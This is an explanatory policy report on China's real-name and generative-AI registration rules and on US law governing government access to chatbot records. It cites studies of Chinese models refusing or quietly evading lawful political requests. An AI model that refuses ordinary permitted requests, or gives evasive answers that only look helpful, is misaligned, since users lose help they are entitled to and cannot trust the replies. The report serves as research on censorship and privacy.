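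A national decision in December 2012 and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 made real-name registration a general duty in China. Phone numbers made this workable because, as The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* explains, a platform can meet the duty by asking for a mobile number, which is already linked to an identity card. Readers normally still see a nickname, but in October 2023 large platforms began requiring popular accounts that discuss subjects such as politics and finance to show their owners' real names.

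The national network identity scheme, in force since 15 July 2025, moves the identity check from the platform to the state:

1. The user opens the Ministry of Public Security's app and registers with an identity document and a face scan.
2. The app issues a "network number", which contains no readable personal details, and a certificate that carries it.
3. When a website has to verify the user, they can choose this credential instead of giving their name and identity number.
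4. The ministry's platform checks it and normally tells the website only whether the check succeeded.

The final measures, which six government departments published in May 2025, let a website receive identity details only if a law requires it to hold them and the user consents. This should reduce leaks from private companies. *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) reports a claim by Lin Wei, a Chinese law professor, that the 67 sites and apps using the scheme collected 89 percent less personal information. But a dissident has much more to fear from the police ministry holding the data than from a shopping site holding it. Each check passes through the ministry's platform, so the ministry can see which service asked about which person and when, unlike the issuer of a zero-knowledge age proof.

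The measures forbid the platform to use the data for anything except identity checks unless the person consents or another law or regulation permits it. The platform also does not have to notify users where a law requires secrecy. These exceptions matter a great deal when the same ministry investigates political offences.

The scheme is formally voluntary for both users and websites. The final text only encourages companies to join, although Lemos describes the scheme as mandatory for them. Websites must also give equal service to people who verify themselves another way. This clause is the main protection against critics' greatest fear, that officials could cut someone off from the whole internet by revoking one credential. If phone numbers remain a real alternative, losing the credential is only an inconvenience. Users must still register by some method, so they can choose only who holds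 their identity data.

About 6 million of China's more than one billion internet users had obtained the official credential by May 2025, according to China Media Project. State television mentioned only once, in passing, that the scheme was voluntary, and a professor said on air that people could eventually use the credential wherever they now show an identity card. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned in a post that the scheme's real purpose was to control behaviour online. The post has since disappeared. A reviewer watching for compulsion should check whether major apps still offer the phone option and whether it takes more steps than the credential.

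### How the duty reaches AI users

A real-name rule written for comment sections may not cover private conversations with a chatbot, since they are not public posts. South Korea's regulator exempted even blogs and social networks, which it treated as private communication.

China's provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover AI-generated text as well as images and voices. Providers must verify users' identities, for example by phone number, identity card or the national network identity service, and must not let unverified users publish content. An April 2023 draft of rules on generative AI would have repeated the identity check requirement for every user. The final version dropped that clause but left the earlier provisions in place, along with separate rules on registering models.

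Chinese chatbot providers commonly ask for a mobile number at sign-up. An investigator who has a chat log can therefore trace the account to a phone number, and the number to an identity card. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't give anyone a number, so the registration requirement mostly affects people without the hardware or skill to do that.

Vietnam's Decree 147, in force since December 2024, requires people to verify their accounts, normally with a Vietnamese mobile number, before they can post, comment or livestream on social networks. This requirement would affect an AI agent that posts through such an account, but it is aimed at social networks rather than private use of a chatbot.

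The case for requiring real names is weaker for chatbots than for comment sections. South Korea wanted to protect people from public insults, which don't occur in a private chat. The potential harm is also greater, because people ask chatbots things they would never post, and might not ask them under their real names. None of the Korean studies measured how often people held back questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

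### The case on fraud

Governments make a stronger case for real-name registration when they cite fraud. A swindler who can open a thousand anonymous accounts can use AI to write to a million people. Requiring a registered phone number for each account makes it harder to open so many and gives the police a lead.

Some research supports this. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared China's two most popular investment platforms, which adopted real-name checks at different times, and found that information quality improved on the platform that introduced them relative to the other. Real-name checks are especially likely to help on investment forums, because people can profit from spreading false rumours about a share and have more to lose if they are identified.

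The results for organised crime are less encouraging. Chinese police reported solving 437,000 telephone and online fraud cases in 2023, 13 years after SIM registration began. Fraud might have been more common without registration, but when criminals use other people's accounts, the checks may lead investigators only to someone like a student who sold a SIM card. A narrower rule could require identification only for accounts that send bulk messages or take payments, which carry most of the fraud risk.

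### Who can connect the nickname to the person

A reviewer of any pseudonymous scheme should ask who can link a pseudonym to a real person, under what order, and who would know about it. A South Korean case shows why the answers matter. In January 2009 police arrested Park Dae-sung, who had criticised economic policy under the name Minerva and predicted the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Prosecutors accused him of spreading false information, and a court acquitted him that April. Caragliano's account does not establish that registration data led police to Park, so the case is weak evidence about the real-name law itself.

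A second, clearer case began in 2010, when a man shared a clip that appeared to show the skater Kim Yuna avoiding a minister's embrace. The minister complained of defamation, and police obtained the man's details from the portal Naver without a warrant. The minister later dropped the complaint, but the man sued Naver. He won a small award on appeal, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2016. Companies that complied with such requests therefore faced little risk of being held liable to their users.

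Investigators in South Korea can request basic subscriber details without a warrant. In July 2022 the Constitutional Court objected that the law on these requests did not require anyone to tell the person afterwards, and a duty to notify took effect in January 2024. Users now have a chance to find out about a request and complain.

In China's network identity system, the ministry that investigates a post also runs the service that records who holds each credential. It can therefore identify the user without help from an outside company, and secrecy rules can keep the user from finding out. A safer design would split the record between two independent bodies, so that neither could identify anyone alone, and require both to wait for a court order. It would also set a deadline for telling the user, which only a judge could postpone.

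## China's registration and security assessment of AI services

Real-name registration lets the Chinese authorities find out who is using a chatbot. A second set of rules governs which chatbots a company may offer to the public and what answers those chatbots may give. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs this second system with its provincial offices, combining permission to operate, content rules and monitoring in one procedure.

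The main regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A national standard, GB/T 45654, sets out the tests. It was published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and has been in force since November 2025. It follows TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that already used keyword lists and banks of test questions.

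### Steps to a launch

A company with its own model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether the rules cover its chatbot. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to research or a company's internal tools.
2. It files a description of its algorithm with the CAC in Beijing.
3. It tests its training data and its model against the national standard.
4. It sends the results to the provincial CAC office, along with its keyword list, its test questions and an account that officials can use. They question the chatbot themselves and forward the application to the national regulator.
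5. The CAC adds the service to a public list and gives it a number, which the company has to display.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement because the algorithm and the generative AI service each need a separate filing. An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through an easier process, registering with the local office.

The security assessment is required only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A 2018 regulation applies a similar phrase to forums, blogs, chat groups and livestreams, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for expression. The CAC reads the phrase broadly, and even carmakers have filed their voice assistants. A company could still argue that a private conversation with a chatbot falls outside the 2018 definition because it has no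 audience.

Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who writes that many AI firms now merely register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who writes that regulators began treating registration more like a licence. Article 17 of the measures requires an assessment and a filing but doesn't say a company must wait for approval. According to China Media Project, in practice a model is legal for use in China only after a successful filing. Sheehan's description therefore fits companies launching their own models, while Zhang's fits the many apps built on another company's model.

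The number of approved services has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025. The CAC's notice about newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 apps on the local registers. These numbers suggest that approval isn't limited to a favoured few, but the notice doesn't include rejected applications or companies that changed their models to avoid rejection.

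### What the tests measure

The standard lists 31 risks that a company has to test for. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, separatism and "harming the national image", but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others include theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information.

| Test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
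|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample before and after collection | No more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items checked by people, 10 percent of the total checked by software | 96 percent acceptable by hand, 98 percent by software |
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None |
| Safety of answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, checked by people and again by software | 90 percent acceptable |
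| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The 90 percent mark applies to the model's own output, before any other software changes it. A company whose model falls short therefore has to change the model, for example by training it on answers that reviewers have approved, rather than just add a keyword filter.

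On paper, the 90 percent mark allows many failures on political questions. At least 50 of the 2,000 questions must cover each of the eight "core values" risks, so a random sample of 1,000 might include only about 25 on each. A model could fail every question on subversion, national image and separatism, about 75 in all, and still score 92.5 percent. The refusal test is stricter, because those three subjects make up at least 60 of its 500 questions, or 12 percent, and a model that answered them all would fail.

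Regulators may require more than the standard does. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Woo later reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that specialised agencies had sprung up to help companies pass.

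The standard is formally a recommendation, although its introduction says it supports the filing process. The editors of the English translation doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

### How one political question is scored

An official might ask a new chatbot, "Is China a democracy?" The standard doesn't provide questions or model answers, and each company writes its own guide for identifying the 31 risks, so the scores below are those a cautious company would probably give.

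| Answer | Is the content acceptable? | Did the model answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "No. One party rules, and voters cannot remove it." | Probably not: it harms the national image | Yes |
| "I can't discuss that. Let's talk about something else." | Yes | No |
| "China practises people's democracy under the leadership of the Party." | Yes | Yes |

A model can't rely on the second answer, refusal, because it fails if it refuses more than 15 of the 300 questions it must answer. These questions have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The regulator set the limit to stop chatbots from avoiding politics, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*. The limit makes chatbots more useful, because a student can ask how the National People's Congress works and get a reply. It also means that a company can't stay neutral on such subjects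 by keeping its chatbot silent, and that the official account is the safest answer on both tests.

### Duties after launch

The company has to update its keywords every week and its test questions every month. It must employ staff to monitor the service and keep up with national policy, and it must reassess the model after an important update. Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how its workers labelled the data and how its algorithm works.

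The company also monitors its users. It must announce that it will suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. The 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report put the limit at three improper questions in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company choose the number. If the company finds someone using the chatbot for illegal activities, Article 14 requires it to act against them, keep the records and report to the authorities.

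A teacher in Chengdu might ask a chatbot three times in one afternoon to help organise a march against a school closure. The company may suspend the account. If it concludes the march would be illegal, it must report the teacher, whose account is probably linked to a phone number and an identity card. The identity rule, the content filter and the reporting duty each have an ordinary justification, but together they can help the police identify someone because of what they asked a chatbot.

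Running the model on a phone doesn't necessarily avoid this. The standard requires on-device services to check generated text against a keyword library and keep safety logs that the device can upload or export. Three of the 133 services that the CAC added in September and October 2026 run on phones.

### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the accompanying standard, GB 45438, is mandatory, unlike the safety standard, and covers both visible labels and hidden metadata identifying the company that produced the content. A visible label helps a pensioner recognise a fake video of a grandchild asking for money. The metadata also helps investigators trace a satirical video to the service that made it, and the company's records may then lead them to the user.

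Rules on human-like AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. Every two hours, they must remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been talking. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that companies have done so.

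Many parents elsewhere would welcome most of these protections. But the same rules also forbid AI companions to promote "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own version. Although the law is about emotional dependence, this political restriction could therefore affect a lonely user who talks to a companion about a grandfather's death in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

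China still has no general AI law. The State Council included one in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but the legislature has not passed it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article that supports AI research and calls for stronger ethics rules and safety supervision. For now, officials can change most of the system through departmental measures and technical standards, without a vote in the legislature.

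### Evidence of political effect

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. No foreign model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Some Chinese answers were false, and one model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

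The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. This could mean that the measures increased refusals, but Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four Chinese models English-language requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place named. The models refused 86 percent of requests naming Chinese cities, 24 percent of those naming foreign cities and 29 percent of those naming invented ones. Kimi, for instance, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but for a Chinese city it refused and pointed to official channels.

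The models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to criticise the government. Averaged across all three kinds of place, they refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government and 42 percent of requests that only criticised it. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could bring people together. However, the models refused more criticism than expected from those findings. Three of the four could reliably tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests, so confusion doesn't explain the refusals.

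Counting only refusals understates the effect in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that 23 percent of answers to political requests in Chinese avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. The gap in open refusals between Chinese and foreign cities was also about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. The scoring rules may encourage evasion, because a test that counts refusals could easily miss a polite answer that doesn't help.

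Neither study shows that regulation caused these patterns. American models, which no Chinese regulator approved, also refused 23 percent of requests concerning China and none concerning foreign cities. Training data can produce a slant without any instruction from officials. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. Political slant also appears outside China. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found ideological differences between models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West, and among American models too.

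Reports of enforcement make the regulatory explanation more convincing. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a campaign between April and July 2025, in which the company 360 and another firm improved their models' accuracy at "blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the authorities also said they had removed 960,000 pieces of content they regarded as illegal or harmful. That total is poor evidence of political censorship by itself, because it doesn't separate dissent from fraud or pornography.

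### What the system does for users and industry

The Jamestown Foundation describes information control as a core design requirement of Chinese AI governance, which is a fair reading of the "core values" rules. But the system also includes duties that would benefit users in any country. Companies need consent to train on personal information, and they must let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, in no more than four clicks if the option is in a menu. The standard also requires companies to check their models for hidden backdoors and accept complaints.

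Regulators have also often given way to industry. The 2023 measures exempt research and internal use and promise "tolerant and cautious" management. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a draft of TC260-003 required companies to get permission before training on what users typed, but the final version let users opt out instead. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside a research institute of the police ministry. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the leadership emphasises control when it feels confident about Chinese technology and emphasises growth when it doesn't.

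Accommodating companies does not necessarily protect their users. A simpler filing process helps a start-up launch sooner but does not change its chatbot's answers about Tiananmen. Fines under the companion rules are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so the main threat to a large company is an order to suspend its service.

### Telling political control from product regulation

Much of the political control comes from vague criteria. "Harming the national image" has no fixed meaning, and a true statement can do it. A company that can't tell where the limit lies has good reason to block more than officials would. A rule against giving instructions for making nerve gas also restricts what a chatbot can say, but an outside expert can check whether an answer breaks it.

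Requiring approval before release gives officials more power under vague criteria, because they can block a service without proving that an answer caused harm. They can leave an application unanswered while a competitor launches. Most countries also require approval before medicines are sold, so the requirement isn't political in itself. But the 2023 measures set no deadline for deciding on a filing and don't require the regulator to give reasons for rejecting one.

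An independent court could correct both problems. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the Communist Party leads the courts, and in 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western idea. The American review framework also has secret criteria and can delay a release, but federal judges can rule against the government, as one did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

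The duty to report users can harm someone even if the chatbot never answers. How dangerous it is depends on what the criminal law covers. Chinese prosecutors have used the crime of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" against activists and people who post criticism online. A duty to report only planned murders or child abuse would put far fewer people at risk.

Filing numbers, labels, complaint channels, privacy rules and tests for discrimination are mostly ordinary product regulation. To judge a registration law in another country, a reviewer can imagine a chatbot that describes that country's government accurately but unflatteringly. If the maker could register the chatbot, and could win in court if an official refused, the law is probably not a tool of censorship.

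## When a government asks for AI usage records

China's rules can require a chatbot company to report a user who plans an unlawful march. American companies have no such general duty, but officials can demand their records, which would identify such a user. Officials have to prove more to get some records than others.

### What the company holds, and for how long

A chatbot account usually has a name and an email address or phone number, plus card details if the user pays. The company logs the time and internet address of each visit and stores the user's prompts, the model's replies and any uploaded files. Many chatbots also keep a "memory" of short notes about the user, such as their job or a child's illness. These notes can remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from. Safety software flags conversations that look dangerous, and it may wrongly flag a crime novelist who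 asks about poisons.

OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days. It can keep data longer for legal or security reasons, as SOFX's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Used in Lawsuits, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2025) noted. Under its consumer terms of autumn 2025, Anthropic kept chats for five years if users let it train on them and for 30 days if they didn't. It could keep conversations that broke its rules for two years, and their safety scores for seven. In 2025, Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but if human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. The conversations that look most suspicious therefore tend to be kept longest, even when they are innocent, such as a novelist's research.

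### The third-party doctrine and its limits

The Fourth Amendment normally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, and it must describe what officers may search. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they hand to a business. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline.

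In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a week of records showing which phone masts a suspect's mobile had used. The Court reasoned that such records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that nobody can live normally without creating them. It called its decision narrow and left open whether police could get records for a shorter period without a warrant.

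In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained a man's phone location data from Google, even though the data covered only two hours of his movements and Google held the records. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a "geofence" warrant to make Google search its location records for every phone within 150 metres during the surrounding hour. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police chose nine to examine more closely and then obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

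The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. Justice Kagan replied that almost everything on a smartphone requires a similar choice. In her view, people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. That court may still allow the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

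### Are chats more like bank records or letters?

A prosecutor can argue that a chatbot user has sent information to a business, just as a bank customer does. The post office may not open a letter without a warrant, but the person who receives it can show it to the police, and the AI company is the recipient of a chat. Many AI companies also use chats to train their models. Justice Alito similarly argued in his *Chatrie* dissent that Google was not a neutral custodian because it used location data to sell advertising. State courts have taken this side too. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole.

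EFF argues that police need a warrant to read a chat, which it compares to a handwritten diary. *Chatrie* makes that argument much stronger. The majority likened location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. A chat history fits that description, because the user can reread it, export it and delete it. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, relied on similar powers over the location records to conclude that they were Chatrie's property. The argument about recipients also goes too far. An online word processor has to read a document to check its spelling, but few people would say this makes the document public.

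Prompts, replies and files are now better compared to letters than to bank records. This isn't settled law, because the Supreme Court majority's remarks about emails and documents explained a decision about something else. As of May 2026, federal courts had apparently not decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The ACLU of Massachusetts thinks the Court is closer than ever to ending the third-party doctrine for sensitive material in the cloud. But the majority did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and a chatbot user's name, card number and internet address still look a lot like bank records.

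### What each kind of demand obtains

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect data held by computer companies. The act requires the government to give stronger justification to obtain more revealing records. The 2024 cloud-reporting proposal seemed to conflict with the act.

| Demand | Who approves it | What it obtains |
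|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Often a prosecutor or an agency, without a judge | Name, address, login times, internet addresses, payment details |
| Court order | A judge, if specific facts suggest the records are relevant to a criminal investigation | Other account records, such as which features someone used and when |
| Warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Prompts, replies, files and memories |
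| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Emergency request | The company, which may refuse | Data it believes will help prevent death or serious injury |

The table assumes that the act treats prompts and replies as "contents". *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) makes a good case that it does, because courts have treated search queries and web forms as contents. By the same reasoning, the government should need a warrant to obtain a safety flag labelled "self-harm", since the label reveals what the conversation was about.

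The act's original wording lets officials obtain some stored content without a warrant. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that this was unconstitutional for email, and technology companies have generally insisted on warrants for content since. OpenAI (2026) says that, except in emergencies, it gives American authorities content only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy. It asks for appropriate legal process "such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", as Pfefferkorn notes.

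Subpoenas are the easiest of these demands to misuse against critics. The Department of Homeland Security has used administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues itself, to try to identify account holders in investigations of speech. Its immigration agency sent nearly 500 to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020, according to EFF. Some were routine, but the agency withdrew others after users or companies challenged them. If an activist posts a public link to a chatbot conversation about avoiding immigration raids, the agency can already read the conversation and would need a subpoena only to get the activist's name.

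OpenAI tells users about a government demand before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this. A judge can forbid it under the Stored Communications Act if telling the user might endanger someone or lead a suspect to destroy evidence. The FBI can usually impose its own ban on disclosing a national security letter, though the company may ask a court to review that ban. When users don't know about a demand, only the company can object before handing over the data.

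### A request for everyone who asked a question

In a hypothetical case, someone smashes a city's number-plate cameras the night before a protest. Detectives have no suspect, so they ask a chatbot company to name everyone in the state who asked in the past month how such cameras work. About 3,000 people did, including reporters, students and drivers disputing fines.

The detectives might try a subpoena, arguing that they want only names. But the company would have to search everyone's prompts to find those names, and the list would reveal what each person had asked. A subpoena should therefore fail, and so should a court order for account records. The request would also break OpenAI's rule that officials must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue".

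A warrant is more likely to succeed. The detectives could say that the company's database probably contains evidence of the crime, which is how the government defended the *Chatrie* warrant. The users could reply that if one person broke the cameras, the search would expose 2,999 others whom nobody had any reason to suspect. Courts disagree about such "reverse" warrants, which police use to look for a suspect when they have only a clue. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court said that a warrant for search histories requires "scrupulous exactitude" because searching the internet is a form of expression. Best Lawyers suggests that an objection to a demand for chatbot content may rest on the First Amendment as much as on the Fourth.

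The detectives would do much better if the vandal had left a note that seemed to be written by a chatbot. They could then ask for the account that received those exact sentences. The emergency exception would not help them, because broken cameras don't threaten anyone's life. A national security letter would not help either, because it is for obtaining limited details about a user in a national security investigation and doesn't authorise a search of prompts.

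The outcome would depend heavily on whether the company resisted. According to Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Chatrie*, the police first wanted more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, so a company that answers one broad request can expect many more.

### Cases so far

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data dates from September 2025. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of several child-abuse websites, whom they knew only by an online name. The suspect had told an undercover agent about harmless ChatGPT prompts, including one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt around 18 April 2025 and received particular replies. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To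 Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) made the case public that October.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thought this warrant was properly narrow because two long and unusual replies were very unlikely to match more than one account. But a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably find 3,000 accounts the same way. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok.

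Private lawsuits can reach many more users. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, because the newspaper wanted evidence of copying. The order covered most consumer accounts, including those of people who had deleted their chats and had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order giving the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

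In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to lawyers for an ex-girlfriend who accused him of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order is hard to reconcile with the Stored Communications Act (SCA) if chats count as "contents", because the act has no general exception for civil cases. But her fear of violence was a strong reason to act quickly.

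People often misread the ruling in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, used Claude to prepare 31 documents about his defence. The FBI found them on devices it seized from his home with a warrant, so Anthropic handed over nothing. Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. The judge added that privilege might have applied if they had.

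*Heppner* was about privilege, and the police had a warrant, so the ruling does not let police read chats without one. In the same month, another federal court protected AI-assisted work that a plaintiff had prepared for a lawsuit, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*.

### When companies contact the police themselves

American law requires companies that find child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. Anthropic made 15,079. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against known images, which involves less guesswork than judging a user's intent.

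Threats of violence are harder to judge. OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police until after the attack. Families of the victims have since sued. Staff had urged OpenAI's leaders to alert police about some violent conversations, but the leaders did not always agree, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts*. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed a university gunman's chats (Fortune, 2026).

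These cases push companies to report more. A company that fails to report a user who later kills someone may be sued or investigated by prosecutors, while a user who is wrongly reported may never learn why the police came. Banks over-report for similar reasons. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) limits this somewhat, since it lets a company volunteer content about a threat only if the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

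### What the published counts leave out

| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests | Requests that produced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 54 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 209 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | Not given |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
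| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The latest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page total about 11 times as many requests as 18 months earlier, though this is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI supplied data for 83 percent of content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Caution about emergency requests is sensible, because in 2021 hackers posing as police used forged ones to get customer data from Apple and Meta. Anthropic supplied data for both of the content requests it received, which covered eight accounts.

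Google publishes much larger totals, but it combines requests across its services, so readers can't tell how many concerned Gemini. The number of national security demands is also unclear, because American law lets companies report them only in ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, so it could have received none, or more than its content and emergency requests combined.

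None of these counts shows how many requests came with a gag order, which agencies sent them or what crimes they concerned. A reverse request that made a company search every user's prompts would count as a single request. The totals also omit civil demands, like the one in California, and chats that police take from a suspect's phone. A law could require companies to publish the number of reverse requests and gag orders without endangering any investigation.

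### Proposals, objections and replies

Congress could amend the Stored Communications Act to classify prompts, replies, files and memories as content and require the government to get a warrant before demanding them. The House passed a similar rule for email by 419 votes to 0 in 2016, but it stalled in the Senate. The Securities and Exchange Commission had objected that civil agencies can't get criminal warrants. Supporters replied that these agencies can demand the records from the user, who then knows about the demand and can object.

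Police may lack probable cause until they have seen some records, but a subpoena would still reveal who owns a known account. Officials can also make a company preserve data for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask, while they look for more evidence.

A complete ban on reverse requests would be harder to defend because it would have blocked the Sherlock Holmes warrant. Congress could instead allow a reverse request only when the description is likely to match a single account, and require a judge to approve each further step, rather than leaving the later choices to the police as the *Chatrie* warrant did.

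**An AI privilege.** Sam Altman argued in July 2025 that people who confide in ChatGPT should have something like the protection they get with a therapist or lawyer. A true privilege would go further than a warrant rule, because it could keep a murderer's chats out of court even if a judge had approved the search. Critics such as Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quoted, say that privileges depend on a trusting relationship with a licensed professional who can be disciplined. OpenAI also has an interest in a privilege, which could help it keep logs from people who sue it.

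Protecting only chats that a lawyer or therapist has directed would cover the strongest cases, with far fewer drawbacks than a broad privilege. But even a broad privilege would do little for dissidents, because an official can use chats to find out who organised a march without presenting them as evidence in court.

**Shorter retention.** A company can't hand over what it has deleted. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Police object that they often learn of a crime months later, and the families in the Tumbler Ridge case would have had less evidence if OpenAI had deleted everything after a week. Companies also need some history to notice a hacker who spreads an attack over many chats. Deleting chats quickly by default and keeping those with specific, reviewed flags for longer would meet most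 of these concerns, provided the company deletes a flagged chat once a reviewer clears it. A court can still suspend any deletion schedule, as the *New York Times* order showed.

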